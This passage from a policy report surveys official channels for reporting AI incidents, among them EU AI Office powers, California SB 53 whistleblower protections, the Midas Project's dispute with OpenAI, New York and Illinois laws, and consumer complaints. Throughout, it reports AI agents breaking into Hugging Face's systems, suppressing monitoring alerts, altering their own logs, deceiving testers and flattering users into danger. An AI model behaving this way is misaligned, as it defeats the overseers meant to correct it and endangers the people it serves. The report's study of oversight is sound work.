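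The Commission's powers over general-purpose models also date from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information under Article 91 and, if the answers are not enough, evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can order a provider to fix a problem or withdraw a model, and can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the AI systems that the office supervises, the Omnibus added powers to inspect and seal premises and to impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to PPC Land.

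These powers make a report to the AI Office more useful than a report to Cal OES, which can't require a company to produce logs. The AI Office needs staff to use them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office (AsiaOne, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

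The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably the better one, because his firm represents providers that receive such requests. Some requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Others went to the makers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

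Euronews reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests, though Constantin, who relayed the report for The Next Web, had not verified it. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The AI Office was thus using its general powers to ask about containment, without first deciding whether each break-in was a serious incident.

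The Commission does not appear to have published how many people have used any of the three forms, and no public enforcement step has been traced to a tip. The known requests seem to have started with public information instead, since anyone could see which companies had not published a training summary, and the break-ins had been in the news since July.

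## Reporting a developer's wrongdoing in the United States

An incident report describes what a model did, while a report of wrongdoing describes what the company did or failed to do. In their letter to OpenAI about Hugging Face, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office published, the 15 attorneys general described both. The incident was the break-in, and the wrongdoing they alleged was that OpenAI "failed to confirm" that its isolated testing environment really was isolated.

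Reports of wrongdoing matter for misalignment because a company can violate SB 53 even if nobody is hurt. An employee who can't show that a model's deception was a critical safety incident may still be able to show that the company lied about the deception.

### False statements and broken promises

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish and must not mislead people about whether they do.

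In the earlier example, a coding model alters its own activity logs and managers decide not to report the episodes. If the company then publishes a risk assessment claiming that it has seen no sign of its model evading oversight, that claim is false and concerns one of the listed routes to catastrophe, a model evading its developer's control. An employee could report the false claim to the Attorney General, using the model's misbehaviour as evidence. If the company's framework promised live monitoring of internal models and the company never installed it, she could report that too.

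SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so the best evidence is usually an internal message or test result showing what the managers knew. A false claim that a chatbot never lies to customers probably has too little to do with catastrophic risk to violate the law. A large developer must follow its framework, but it decides how demanding that framework is. It can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

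### Who can report, and to whom

Sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the California Labor Code protect covered employees, whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition names no job titles. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one might include only the safety staff who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

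The Labor Code has its own, slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident. It counts the theft of a model's weights if the theft damages property, even if nobody is injured, and it includes general-purpose models below the computing threshold. This affects which employees are covered, but not what the company must report to Cal OES. A security engineer who guards against thefts that would only damage property is more likely to be covered, but the company would not have to report such a theft.

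A covered employee can report either of two things, if she has reasonable cause to believe it:

- the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk;
- the company has violated SB 53's rules for developers.

The danger need not involve a breach of law. This is new, because California's general whistleblower law protects only reports of violations. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which has a high threshold for casualties or damage. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough. An engineer who has caught a model lying to its testers would struggle to estimate whether the risk meets that threshold. If the company has also misdescribed the behaviour in public, she would do better to report that violation, which doesn't require her to estimate casualties.

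A covered employee can make either kind of report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists, the public, or Cal OES, even though Cal OES receives the companies' own incident reports.

SB 53's protections apply only at frontier developers. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only two companies publicly known to qualify, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI was publicly known to be a large frontier developer. Staff at other companies may know that their employer has passed the computing threshold but hasn't announced it.

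### What the general whistleblower law adds

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law to a government agency or to someone at work with authority over them or over the problem. SB 53 leaves this protection in place and confirms that staff who are not covered employees keep their right to report violations under Section 1102.5.

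A marketing manager who knows that her company's risk assessment is false can therefore tell the Attorney General. She could also tell Cal OES, since it is a government agency. The Institute for Law & AI lists other violations that any employee could report, including failing to publish a transparency report, breaching the company's framework and failing to report a critical safety incident. An employee who reports that last violation will normally have to describe the incident, so the state can learn of it even if managers wanted to keep it quiet.

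The employee may not know whether the company has already reported the incident, because companies' reports are confidential. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that it hasn't. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident, so that worried employees don't go to the Attorney General unnecessarily.

The Attorney General also runs a whistleblower hotline and refers calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation. Covered employees can use it to report catastrophic risks as well as violations.

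None of this protects contractors or the staff of outside evaluation companies. This is a serious gap because frontier developers often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), and those people are well placed to catch a model deceiving its testers. A contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that she is really an employee. The AI Office's whistleblower tool, by contrast, accepts reports from contractors. The Labor Code also covers only people whose employment contracts are under California law.

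| Sender | What California law protects | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Reports of danger from a catastrophic risk, and of violations | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and certain covered colleagues; for violations, any government agency |
| Other employee of a frontier developer | Reports of violations only | Any government agency, and people at the company with authority over the employee or the problem |
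| Contractor or outside evaluator | Nothing specific | Can write to the Attorney General, at their own risk |

### Reporting inside the company

A large developer must let covered employees raise concerns anonymously and send them monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must also share those concerns and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. Directors should therefore hear about an employee's concern that a model evades oversight, even if the executive in charge wants to withhold it.

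The Institute for Law & AI warns that SB 53 lets an employee use the internal channel if she believes her concern in good faith, but protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for the belief. If the company works out who she is and fires her over a sincere but poorly supported concern, she may have no claim under the law. The law doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying to identify her. It also doesn't specify who should run the channel, so the company's own lawyers could run it.

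Company policies can be broader than the law. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, asks staff to raise good-faith AI safety concerns that discussion has not resolved, even if they involve no risk of mass casualties. OpenAI has had an anonymous reporting line for its employees since April 2024, and acknowledges their right to go to government agencies, including the California Attorney General's Office.

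AIWI warns that such policies usually don't create rights that employees can enforce in court. It also cites research that found that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. This suggests that a company's own reporting channel is no substitute for legal protection. It doesn't prove that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally, because most employees with a concern presumably tell a manager first.

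### If the company retaliates

An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even if she had reported nothing.

She can also ask for a court order to stop the retaliation while the case continues. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other employees from reporting. The judge can't suspend the order during an appeal. If she wins, the company may have to pay her lawyers' fees. SB 53 also bars developers from using contracts, such as confidentiality agreements, to prevent these reports, and requires them to tell covered employees about their rights.

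Under the Labor Code, the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each retaliation violation. SB 53's million-dollar penalty doesn't cover retaliation. A $10,000 fine would matter little to a large developer, but the developer might not want a former safety researcher to testify about its models in open court.

### Criticisms and a partial defence

Two weeks after the Governor signed SB 53, Luskin (2025), a researcher at Princeton University, argued in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law's narrow definitions would discourage people from coming forward and lead to long, expensive lawsuits. She objected that it excludes contractors, consultants, outside auditors and employees whose work doesn't concern critical safety incidents. She also thought its thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion had no precedent in whistleblower law. The Dodd-Frank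 Act, a federal financial regulation law, protects people who report in good faith whatever sum is at stake.

Luskin's criticism of the thresholds is right about reports of danger, but it overstates the problem for reports as a whole. She lists only three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, leaving out deception, the one that doesn't require harm. She also says whistleblowers would have to show that a risk is foreseeable and material, but the statute requires only reasonable cause to believe that it is. Reports of violations have no casualty threshold, so an engineer who reports that her company skipped a promised safeguard doesn't need to argue that anyone would have died.

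Her point about remedies is stronger. The Legislature did not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages for covered employees, or set a time limit for suing. Luskin notes that California courts already let some employees sue when a dismissal violates public policy, and SB 53 lets employees use its remedies alongside those in other laws. Still, someone deciding whether to risk her career would want to know, without first asking a lawyer, what she could recover.

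The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when a company hasn't broken the law, so a report of a lawful danger might not lead to any action. SB 53 also doesn't require the Attorney General's office to keep the sender's identity confidential. The law's exemption from public records requests doesn't mention reports from staff who aren't covered employees.

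The best defence of the law is that it keeps the old protection for reports of violations while adding protection for reports of danger, and SB 53 created several new duties that companies can violate. The Institute for Law & AI considers this the law's major success, because employees who contradict a company's published safety claims to the authorities now have legal protection. It also sees an advantage in protecting reports of lawful danger only from covered employees, who are probably best able to judge a catastrophic risk. That argument works better for biological risks than for deception by models, since a junior engineer reading logs may be the first to notice deceptive behaviour.

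### The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI

Outsiders can also accuse a developer of breaking its framework, as the Midas Project did in February 2026. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first launch the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out safeguards for dangerous capabilities. Five days later, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the group's claim that the release lacked safeguards the framework required.

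The missing safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The accusation was therefore about misalignment, but the Midas Project only had to show that OpenAI had promised safeguards and not put them in place, not that the model had done any of these things.

#### What the framework required

The text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mostly supports the Midas Project. A table lists the safeguards for a model with High cybersecurity capability, including safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". It has no exception for models that can't work alone for long periods.

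OpenAI replied that it meant to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The quoted words appear in the table's column describing the risk, not the one listing the safeguards. A separate table already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has both long-range autonomy and High capability in any area, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity entry would add very little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by an outside reader, had given roughly the Midas Project's interpretation in April 2025, before the dispute, but qualified it with "probably".

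In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. It also admitted that its monitoring of models used inside the company ran after the fact and would not have been adequate for the kind of safeguards report at issue. OpenAI's interpretation of the framework is therefore crucial, because if the framework did require those safeguards, the company would have had difficulty claiming that it had them.

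The company's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy was also uncertain. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes, supported by its internal experts' judgments. According to the same document, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, saw the model continue to make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This makes OpenAI's claim less convincing, though it doesn't prove that the model could have carried out an attack without human direction.

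OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A sincere misreading might not be a complete defence, because SB 53's good-faith exception applies to false statements, not to the duty to follow a framework.

#### Which document was binding

Another difficulty is that SB 53 enforces only the document that serves as the company's framework under that law. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a separate framework aimed at legal requirements in California and Europe. This new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is identified in its text as OpenAI's framework under SB 53. It is unclear which document had that role in February.

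The new framework is harder to violate because its mitigation section commits OpenAI to "appropriate safety mitigations" and lets the company judge what is appropriate. The section also commits OpenAI to not releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. If OpenAI skipped a safeguard promised only in the Preparedness Framework, it would probably not breach its duty to follow its SB 53 framework, but it could still break the law by falsely claiming to have used the safeguard. Other developers could also keep specific promises out of their legally binding frameworks, which would leave employees with fewer violations to report.

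#### The aftermath

The Midas Project renewed its accusation after the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that agents able to work by themselves for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. His argument concerns later models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI broke its framework in February, but it does make OpenAI's February excuse much less convincing for the models that attacked Hugging Face. Other experts thought those models might have reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about that level, and said it would publish its findings after a review. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety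 Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

The public official response to the February accusation has been minimal. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Its November lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't rely on SB 53. It is unclear whether the Midas Project sent the office a formal complaint. SB 53 did not create a form for one, since the Cal OES portal is for reporting incidents.

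The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published both its promise and a frank account of its monitoring. If a company falsely claimed to have the safeguards it had promised, an outsider comparing its documents would find nothing wrong, so someone inside the company would have to report it.

### Other states and the federal government

Even without a law like SB 53, a state can pursue a company for hiding safety problems. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they had knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. The state's attorney general also accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). An employee who had written or seen such warnings would be an important witness.

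It is less clear where in the federal government an employee should report wrongdoing. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to "a federal authority", but the Institute for Law & AI found in early 2026 that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. Luskin was unsure whether a member of Congress would count as a federal authority.

Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, proposed broader protection in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bipartisan bill was still a proposal when Luskin recommended it that October. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who disclose a possible AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith, without requiring them to prove that the company had broken the law or that anybody might die. It would also void agreements, permitted under SB 53, that force whistleblowers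 into private arbitration.

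## Other official channels that take reports about AI

With no comprehensive federal AI law, other states are building channels like California's. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy California's definition of a critical safety incident, so an event that falls outside one law will usually fall outside all three. The three laws differ in how soon officials hear about an incident and what they can do next.

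### New York

From 1 January 2027, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires DIGIT to set up a reporting mechanism that the public can also use. The mechanism must ask for the same four items as California's form, including the reasons the incident qualifies as critical.

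New York opened its RAISE Portal in November 2026, but it is unclear whether it has a form the public can use yet. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the portal as a place for large developers to register. The law doesn't take effect until January, so DIGIT still has time to add a public form.

New York's rule gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when a developer determines, or learns enough to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If New York's rule had been in force and the attack had qualified, OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July.

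California's wording leaves open when the reporting period starts if a company learns in August that an event in July involved deception. In New York, the 72 hours would presumably run from the day the company had reason to believe that the event met the definition. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to keep checking whether an event meets the definition while they investigate, and not to assume they can wait for final confirmation. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

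DIGIT must review developers' reports but does not have to review the public's, and the section does not require it to reply to anyone. It has more freedom than Cal OES to share what it receives. It may send reports to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. These reports include large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, which California's law does not list among the documents Cal OES may pass on.

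Arnold and Llerena criticise states that restrict the sharing of such assessments. They argue that other officials should hear about deceptive behaviour that isn't reportable, for example. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already have.

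New York will also continue to receive incident reports if the federal government sets up its own reporting system, because a developer that chooses to follow an approved federal rule must send DIGIT a copy of each report it files. California does not require copies.

DIGIT had only just begun hiring in September, when the Governor announced its first full-time employee, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Unlike Cal OES, it will have support from a research centre, which the state has set up at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and to help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The centre's researchers might recognise a model's deception more readily than a cybersecurity team would, but the state has not announced that they will review incident reports.

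From 2028, DIGIT must produce a yearly report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. Its recommendations may cover the definition of an incident, unlike those in California's yearly reviews.

New York's Attorney General has created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). As in California, someone who knows that a company hid an incident can't sue under the Act.

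### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires frontier developers to report an incident within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The Attorney General therefore receives reports directly, whereas California's depends on another office to pass them on.

After consulting the Attorney General, the agency must set up a way for developers and the public to submit reports. The Act sets no separate date for opening it. Both offices must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Covered employees can report to more official recipients than in California. They may report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the emergency agency, or use the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline.

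Three other provisions could make the Illinois channel work better:

- Large developers must pay the cost of administering the Act, so the agency may find it easier to hire enough people to read reports.
- The agency must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, which would show employees and the public which companies are covered.
- From 2028, large developers must hire independent auditors to check whether they comply with the Act's safety framework rules.

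The audits could be the most useful of the three for detecting misalignment. A framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and auditors may see unredacted documents. An auditor might find that engineers had recorded a model disabling its monitoring but nobody had asked whether the event was reportable. The company must publish the auditor's report, with redactions. But the audit covers the framework rules rather than the reporting duty, so an auditor would probably find a missing report only while checking the company's process.

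Illinois officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The permission to share doesn't mention internal-use summaries. The state's first annual report is due by 1 January 2029.

A separate, broader Illinois bill, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, proposed that the Attorney General accept public reports of safety incidents involving chatbots as well as frontier models. People can already make many of the same complaints under consumer-protection law.

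### Consumer complaints

Consumer-protection law covers how businesses treat their customers, so it has no 50-casualty threshold. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and every state has a comparable law. Under the federal law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Neither test requires proof that the company meant to hurt anyone.

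California's AI safety law does not cover the lie that the assistant described earlier tells a patient about her medicine schedule, but that deception would be central to a consumer case. Officials would still have to connect the lie to the company's conduct, perhaps by showing that it advertised the assistant as reliable or kept selling it after learning that the assistant hid its actions.

By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT under this kind of law, the Associated Press reported. The states allege that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people towards suicide or violence. They also say the chatbots pretend to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving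 the model.

Even if every allegation is true, most of these conversations would probably not be critical safety incidents, for the same reasons as in the earlier flattering chatbot case. The states can instead argue that the company sold a product that misled or endangered its users.

The Associated Press does not mention consumer complaints, so it is unclear whether any contributed to the suits. In 2025, however, *Wired* magazine obtained 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Most concerned ordinary matters such as subscriptions, but several described delusions that users or relatives blamed on the chatbot. These people did not need to know what caused the pattern of behaviour they reported or whether it increased the risk of a catastrophe.

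#### Filing a complaint

Anyone can report a business to the FTC through its fraud-reporting website. The agency adds reports to a database that federal, state and local law enforcement agencies can search, and investigators use it to look for patterns. The FTC doesn't resolve individual complaints. State attorneys general have their own complaint forms, and many of their offices forward a complaint to the company and ask it to respond, so a person who wants an answer is more likely to get one from a state office.

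Texas has a channel specifically for AI. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires the state's Attorney General to take complaints about violations online. Texas residents can use the channel when acting for themselves or their households, but not in the course of their work.

A complaint through this mechanism lets the Attorney General demand information from the company, a power Cal OES lacks. That information can include a description of the system's training data, its known limitations and how the company monitors it after release. If he finds a violation, he must normally give the company 60 days to fix it before suing. Penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation that can't be fixed.

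The Texas law is weaker on misalignment than this procedure suggests. It prohibits AI systems intended to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. A company that accidentally trained a chatbot to agree with everything, including a user's plan to hurt himself, could argue that it had no such intent. A complaint under the state's general consumer law might have a better chance.

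New York has dealt more directly with this problem for children. According to The Paypers, a law signed in October 2026 restricts chatbots that emotionally manipulate minors, flatter them or agree with them too readily. It takes effect on 1 June 2027 and applies whether or not the chatbot's developer has trained a frontier model.

Consumer complaints have the same blind spot as victims' reports, because customers never see what a model does inside the company.

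### Outside the United States

#### The United Kingdom

Britain has no AI regulator, so a person with a complaint has to find the regulator whose work is closest to the problem. The data protection regulator can consider a complaint that a chatbot invented a criminal record for a real person, because the law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. Ofcom, the communications regulator, takes complaints about online services but does not rule on individual cases.

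The Yellow Card scheme, run by the medicines and medical devices regulator, is probably the most useful form for safety. Patients and health workers can use it to report problems with medical software, and the regulator asks for reports of near misses as well as injuries. If the hospital's dosing software counted as a medical device, the pharmacist who caught the absurd dose could report it, even though no patient took the drug. A general chatbot that gives bad medical advice would usually fall outside the scheme, because its maker doesn't sell it as a medical device.

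British whistleblowing law is also broader than California's in that it can protect a worker who discloses a danger to anyone's health or safety, with no minimum number of casualties. But the worker would have to choose among regulators that each cover only part of the problem.

The UK government has staff who understand misaligned behaviour. Schwab and colleagues report that its AI Security Institute recorded 19 events, across 10 evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The institute found these events through its own testing, without relying on the public to notice them. It can't fine companies or order them to change a product.

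#### China

China has two relevant channels, one for content and one for cybersecurity. Its 2023 rules on generative AI services give users the right to report a non-compliant service to the authorities and require providers to handle complaints. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the problem by measures such as further training, and tell the authorities. The internet regulator also runs a national centre that takes public reports of illegal and harmful online information.

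These rules cover political speech as well as dangerous advice, so many reports will not concern safety. Chinese users can still complain about a single bad answer without proving injury. A chatbot that misleads its developer but produces lawful text would fall outside this channel.

Since November 2025, network operators in China have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in some cases within an hour, and the regulator has opened a hotline for these reports. The duty depends on damage to networks, systems or data. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers, the victim might therefore have to report it, whether or not the agent had deceived anybody.

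#### Australia

Australia's eSafety Commissioner has a working online form for reporting certain kinds of harmful content, including sexual images of real people made with AI. The commissioner can order a service to remove such an image, usually within 24 hours. The form helps people harmed by an AI system's output but is of little use to someone worried about how a model behaves.

### How common official channels are

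Two comparisons published in 2026 suggest that few countries have a mature system. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* assessed 24 countries using public information available by the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment treats these as one indicator, so a country that collects reports of harm but ignores near misses could score the same as one that does both poorly. The conference is based in China, and its contributors included Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. It warned against reading the results as a ranking.

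Schwab and colleagues examined the laws, guidance and strategies of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. Eleven had at least one provision in each of four areas, including the reporting of serious incidents. This count is generous, because only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law and a reporting provision doesn't have to include a public form. They found that reporting duties generally rely on systems built for other purposes and apply to companies that deploy AI rather than those that build the models. They found no duty to report near misses, which fits their broader conclusion that enforcement tends to come only after harm.

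Official channels rarely publish what they receive. New York and Illinois, like California, exempt incident reports from public records requests and will release only combined information. Private incident databases publish individual cases, but they can't compel a company to answer.

| Channel | Who may report | What it accepts | Must harm come first? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT, New York (from January 2027) | Frontier developers, who must; the public, who may | Critical safety incidents | Yes, except for some deception of the developer | Review of developers' reports; optional review of the public's |
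| Emergency management agency, Illinois (from 2027) | Frontier developers, who must; the public, who may | Critical safety incidents | Yes, except for some deception of the developer | As in New York; developers also report to the Attorney General |
| Attorney General, Texas | Texas residents acting as consumers | Violations of the state's AI law | No, but most bans depend on intent | Possible demand for information, then 60 days for the company to fix the problem |
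| Federal Trade Commission | Anyone | Fraud and unfair or deceptive practices | No | Entry in a database for investigators; no individual ruling |
| Yellow Card scheme, United Kingdom | Patients, carers and health workers | Problems with medical devices, including software | No; covers people almost injured | Assessment by the medical regulator |
| Internet regulator, China | Users and the public | Illegal or harmful content | No | Possible order to the provider |
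| eSafety Commissioner, Australia | People in Australia | Harmful online content, including AI-made sexual images | The content must exist | Possible removal order |

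## Whether outsiders can recognise misalignment and a portal can see the pattern

Most of the channels described so far take reports from the public, so they depend on what people outside AI companies can notice. There is a plausible argument that outsiders will hardly ever notice behavioural misalignment. It has four premises:

- Much of the behaviour happens in internal use, where outsiders can't see it.
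- Deception often has no visible victim.
- A single transcript seldom shows whether a model made a mistake or pursued a goal.
- People report an event only if they know that it qualifies.

If all four premises hold, a public portal will collect complaints about harm and annoyance while the most worrying behaviour goes unreported. Each premise is partly true, but outsiders have sometimes caught misbehaving models before the developer did. The history of car and drug safety also suggests that officials can miss a pattern even when the public describes it accurately.

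### Behaviour inside the company

Customers could not have seen agents suppress monitoring alerts inside OpenAI, but outsiders can sometimes detect internal agents that leave traces on other people's computers. Hugging Face caught the July 2026 intrusion itself, and independent researchers found the agents' edits on the German site DseWiki. In both cases, the people who noticed had technical skills. A portal might therefore learn more about internal models from system administrators than from chatbot users, and it would need to ask administrators for different evidence, such as server logs and network addresses.

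These cases can't show how much outsiders miss, because the public hears only about episodes that somebody caught. If California's count of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI is right, outsiders missed some of them, and probably most.

### Deception without a victim

People who have been deceived often don't realise it. If an assistant falsely claims to have backed up a file, its user won't know to complain until the disk fails.

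But a lie about an action is easy to check when somebody else keeps a record of it. A programmer can read the history of changes to a file, and a bank can count the payments that left its accounts. The agent would have to falsify those records too to avoid being caught. Outsiders are therefore more likely to catch an agent that acts on systems they control than a chatbot that only talks to them.

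The person who reports a problem also need not be the person the model misled. Relatives wrote some of the complaints to the FTC about users' delusions. Bommasani and colleagues prefer public disclosure partly because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify harm from a technology. Sidhu and colleagues add that companies may be unable to detect some incidents whose effects are spread thinly, and so depend entirely on reports from the people affected. Both points concern harm, so they are good reasons to expect outsiders to notice a chatbot that flatters people into danger, but not one that deceives its developer's monitors.

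### Mistake or goal

Language models often say false things without any purpose an observer could identify. Suppose an email assistant claims to have sent a message that it never sent. The transcript could look the same whether the assistant misread an error code or was rewarded in training for appearing to finish tasks.

An investigator has to repeat the task under different conditions to tell deception from simple error. She might run it 50 times in a setting where admitting failure ends the session, and 50 times where it has no consequence. If the assistant makes false claims in 12 runs of the first setting and one of the second, simple error is a poor explanation. A developer can run this test easily. An outside researcher can run it on a public model, but the developer may change the model before she finishes. An ordinary customer has only one conversation and no reason to repeat the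 task.

A portal could partly make up for outsiders' difficulty in recognising misalignment by pooling their reports. An assistant that was merely confused should sometimes report failure after succeeding, as well as success after failing. If 300 people sent transcripts and nearly all the errors made the assistant look better than it was, officials would have a reason to ask the developer for a controlled test. The pattern would not be strong evidence of misalignment, because people are more likely to complain about a false claim of success than about a false claim of failure. But officials need only enough evidence to justify an investigation, and can assess the model's goals later.

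### Knowing what qualifies

Few members of the public could explain why an event meets California's deception clause, and even trained professionals have trouble with simpler reporting systems. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updates a 2009 review by the same group, which found that health workers' knowledge and attitudes were strongly related to their failure to report drug reactions. According to Sidhu and colleagues, little work has been done on helping people with limited technical knowledge report AI incidents.

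This obstacle is the easiest of the four to remove, since it comes mostly from the design of the form. People could describe what happened, as they do in complaints to the FTC, and agency staff could decide which law applies, if there are enough staff to read the reports.

### What car complaints revealed, and what officials missed

The closest American equivalent of a public AI portal is probably the one for car defects. Anybody can report a vehicle fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its Office of Defects Investigation looks for patterns, investigates the most serious ones and can require a recall. NHTSA says it has influenced the recall of an average of nearly 9 million vehicles a year since 2000, and public complaints are its main source for identifying safety problems.

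The DOT Office of Inspector General's audit report *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) describes how NHTSA handled complaints about car safety. In 2014 it received nearly 78,000, or about 330 per working day. One employee read them all, deciding within seconds whether each deserved more attention, and spent about half his day on other work. He forwarded roughly 10% to eight specialists. He estimated that 50% to 75% of complaints named the wrong part of the car and that about a quarter contained too little information to show whether there was a safety problem.

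The auditors were examining how NHTSA had missed a defect in General Motors (GM) cars. The ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position, for example when the driver's knee hit the key ring, which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and the recalls eventually covered 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. By June 2015, investigators and claims administrators had linked the defect to more than 110 deaths.

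Members of the public had recognised the problem years earlier. In September 2003 the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had shut off three times when a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under "Unknown or Other" and headlight switches. In June 2005 the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt sent the agency a letter that identified the ignition switch as the cause and called the problem "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one."

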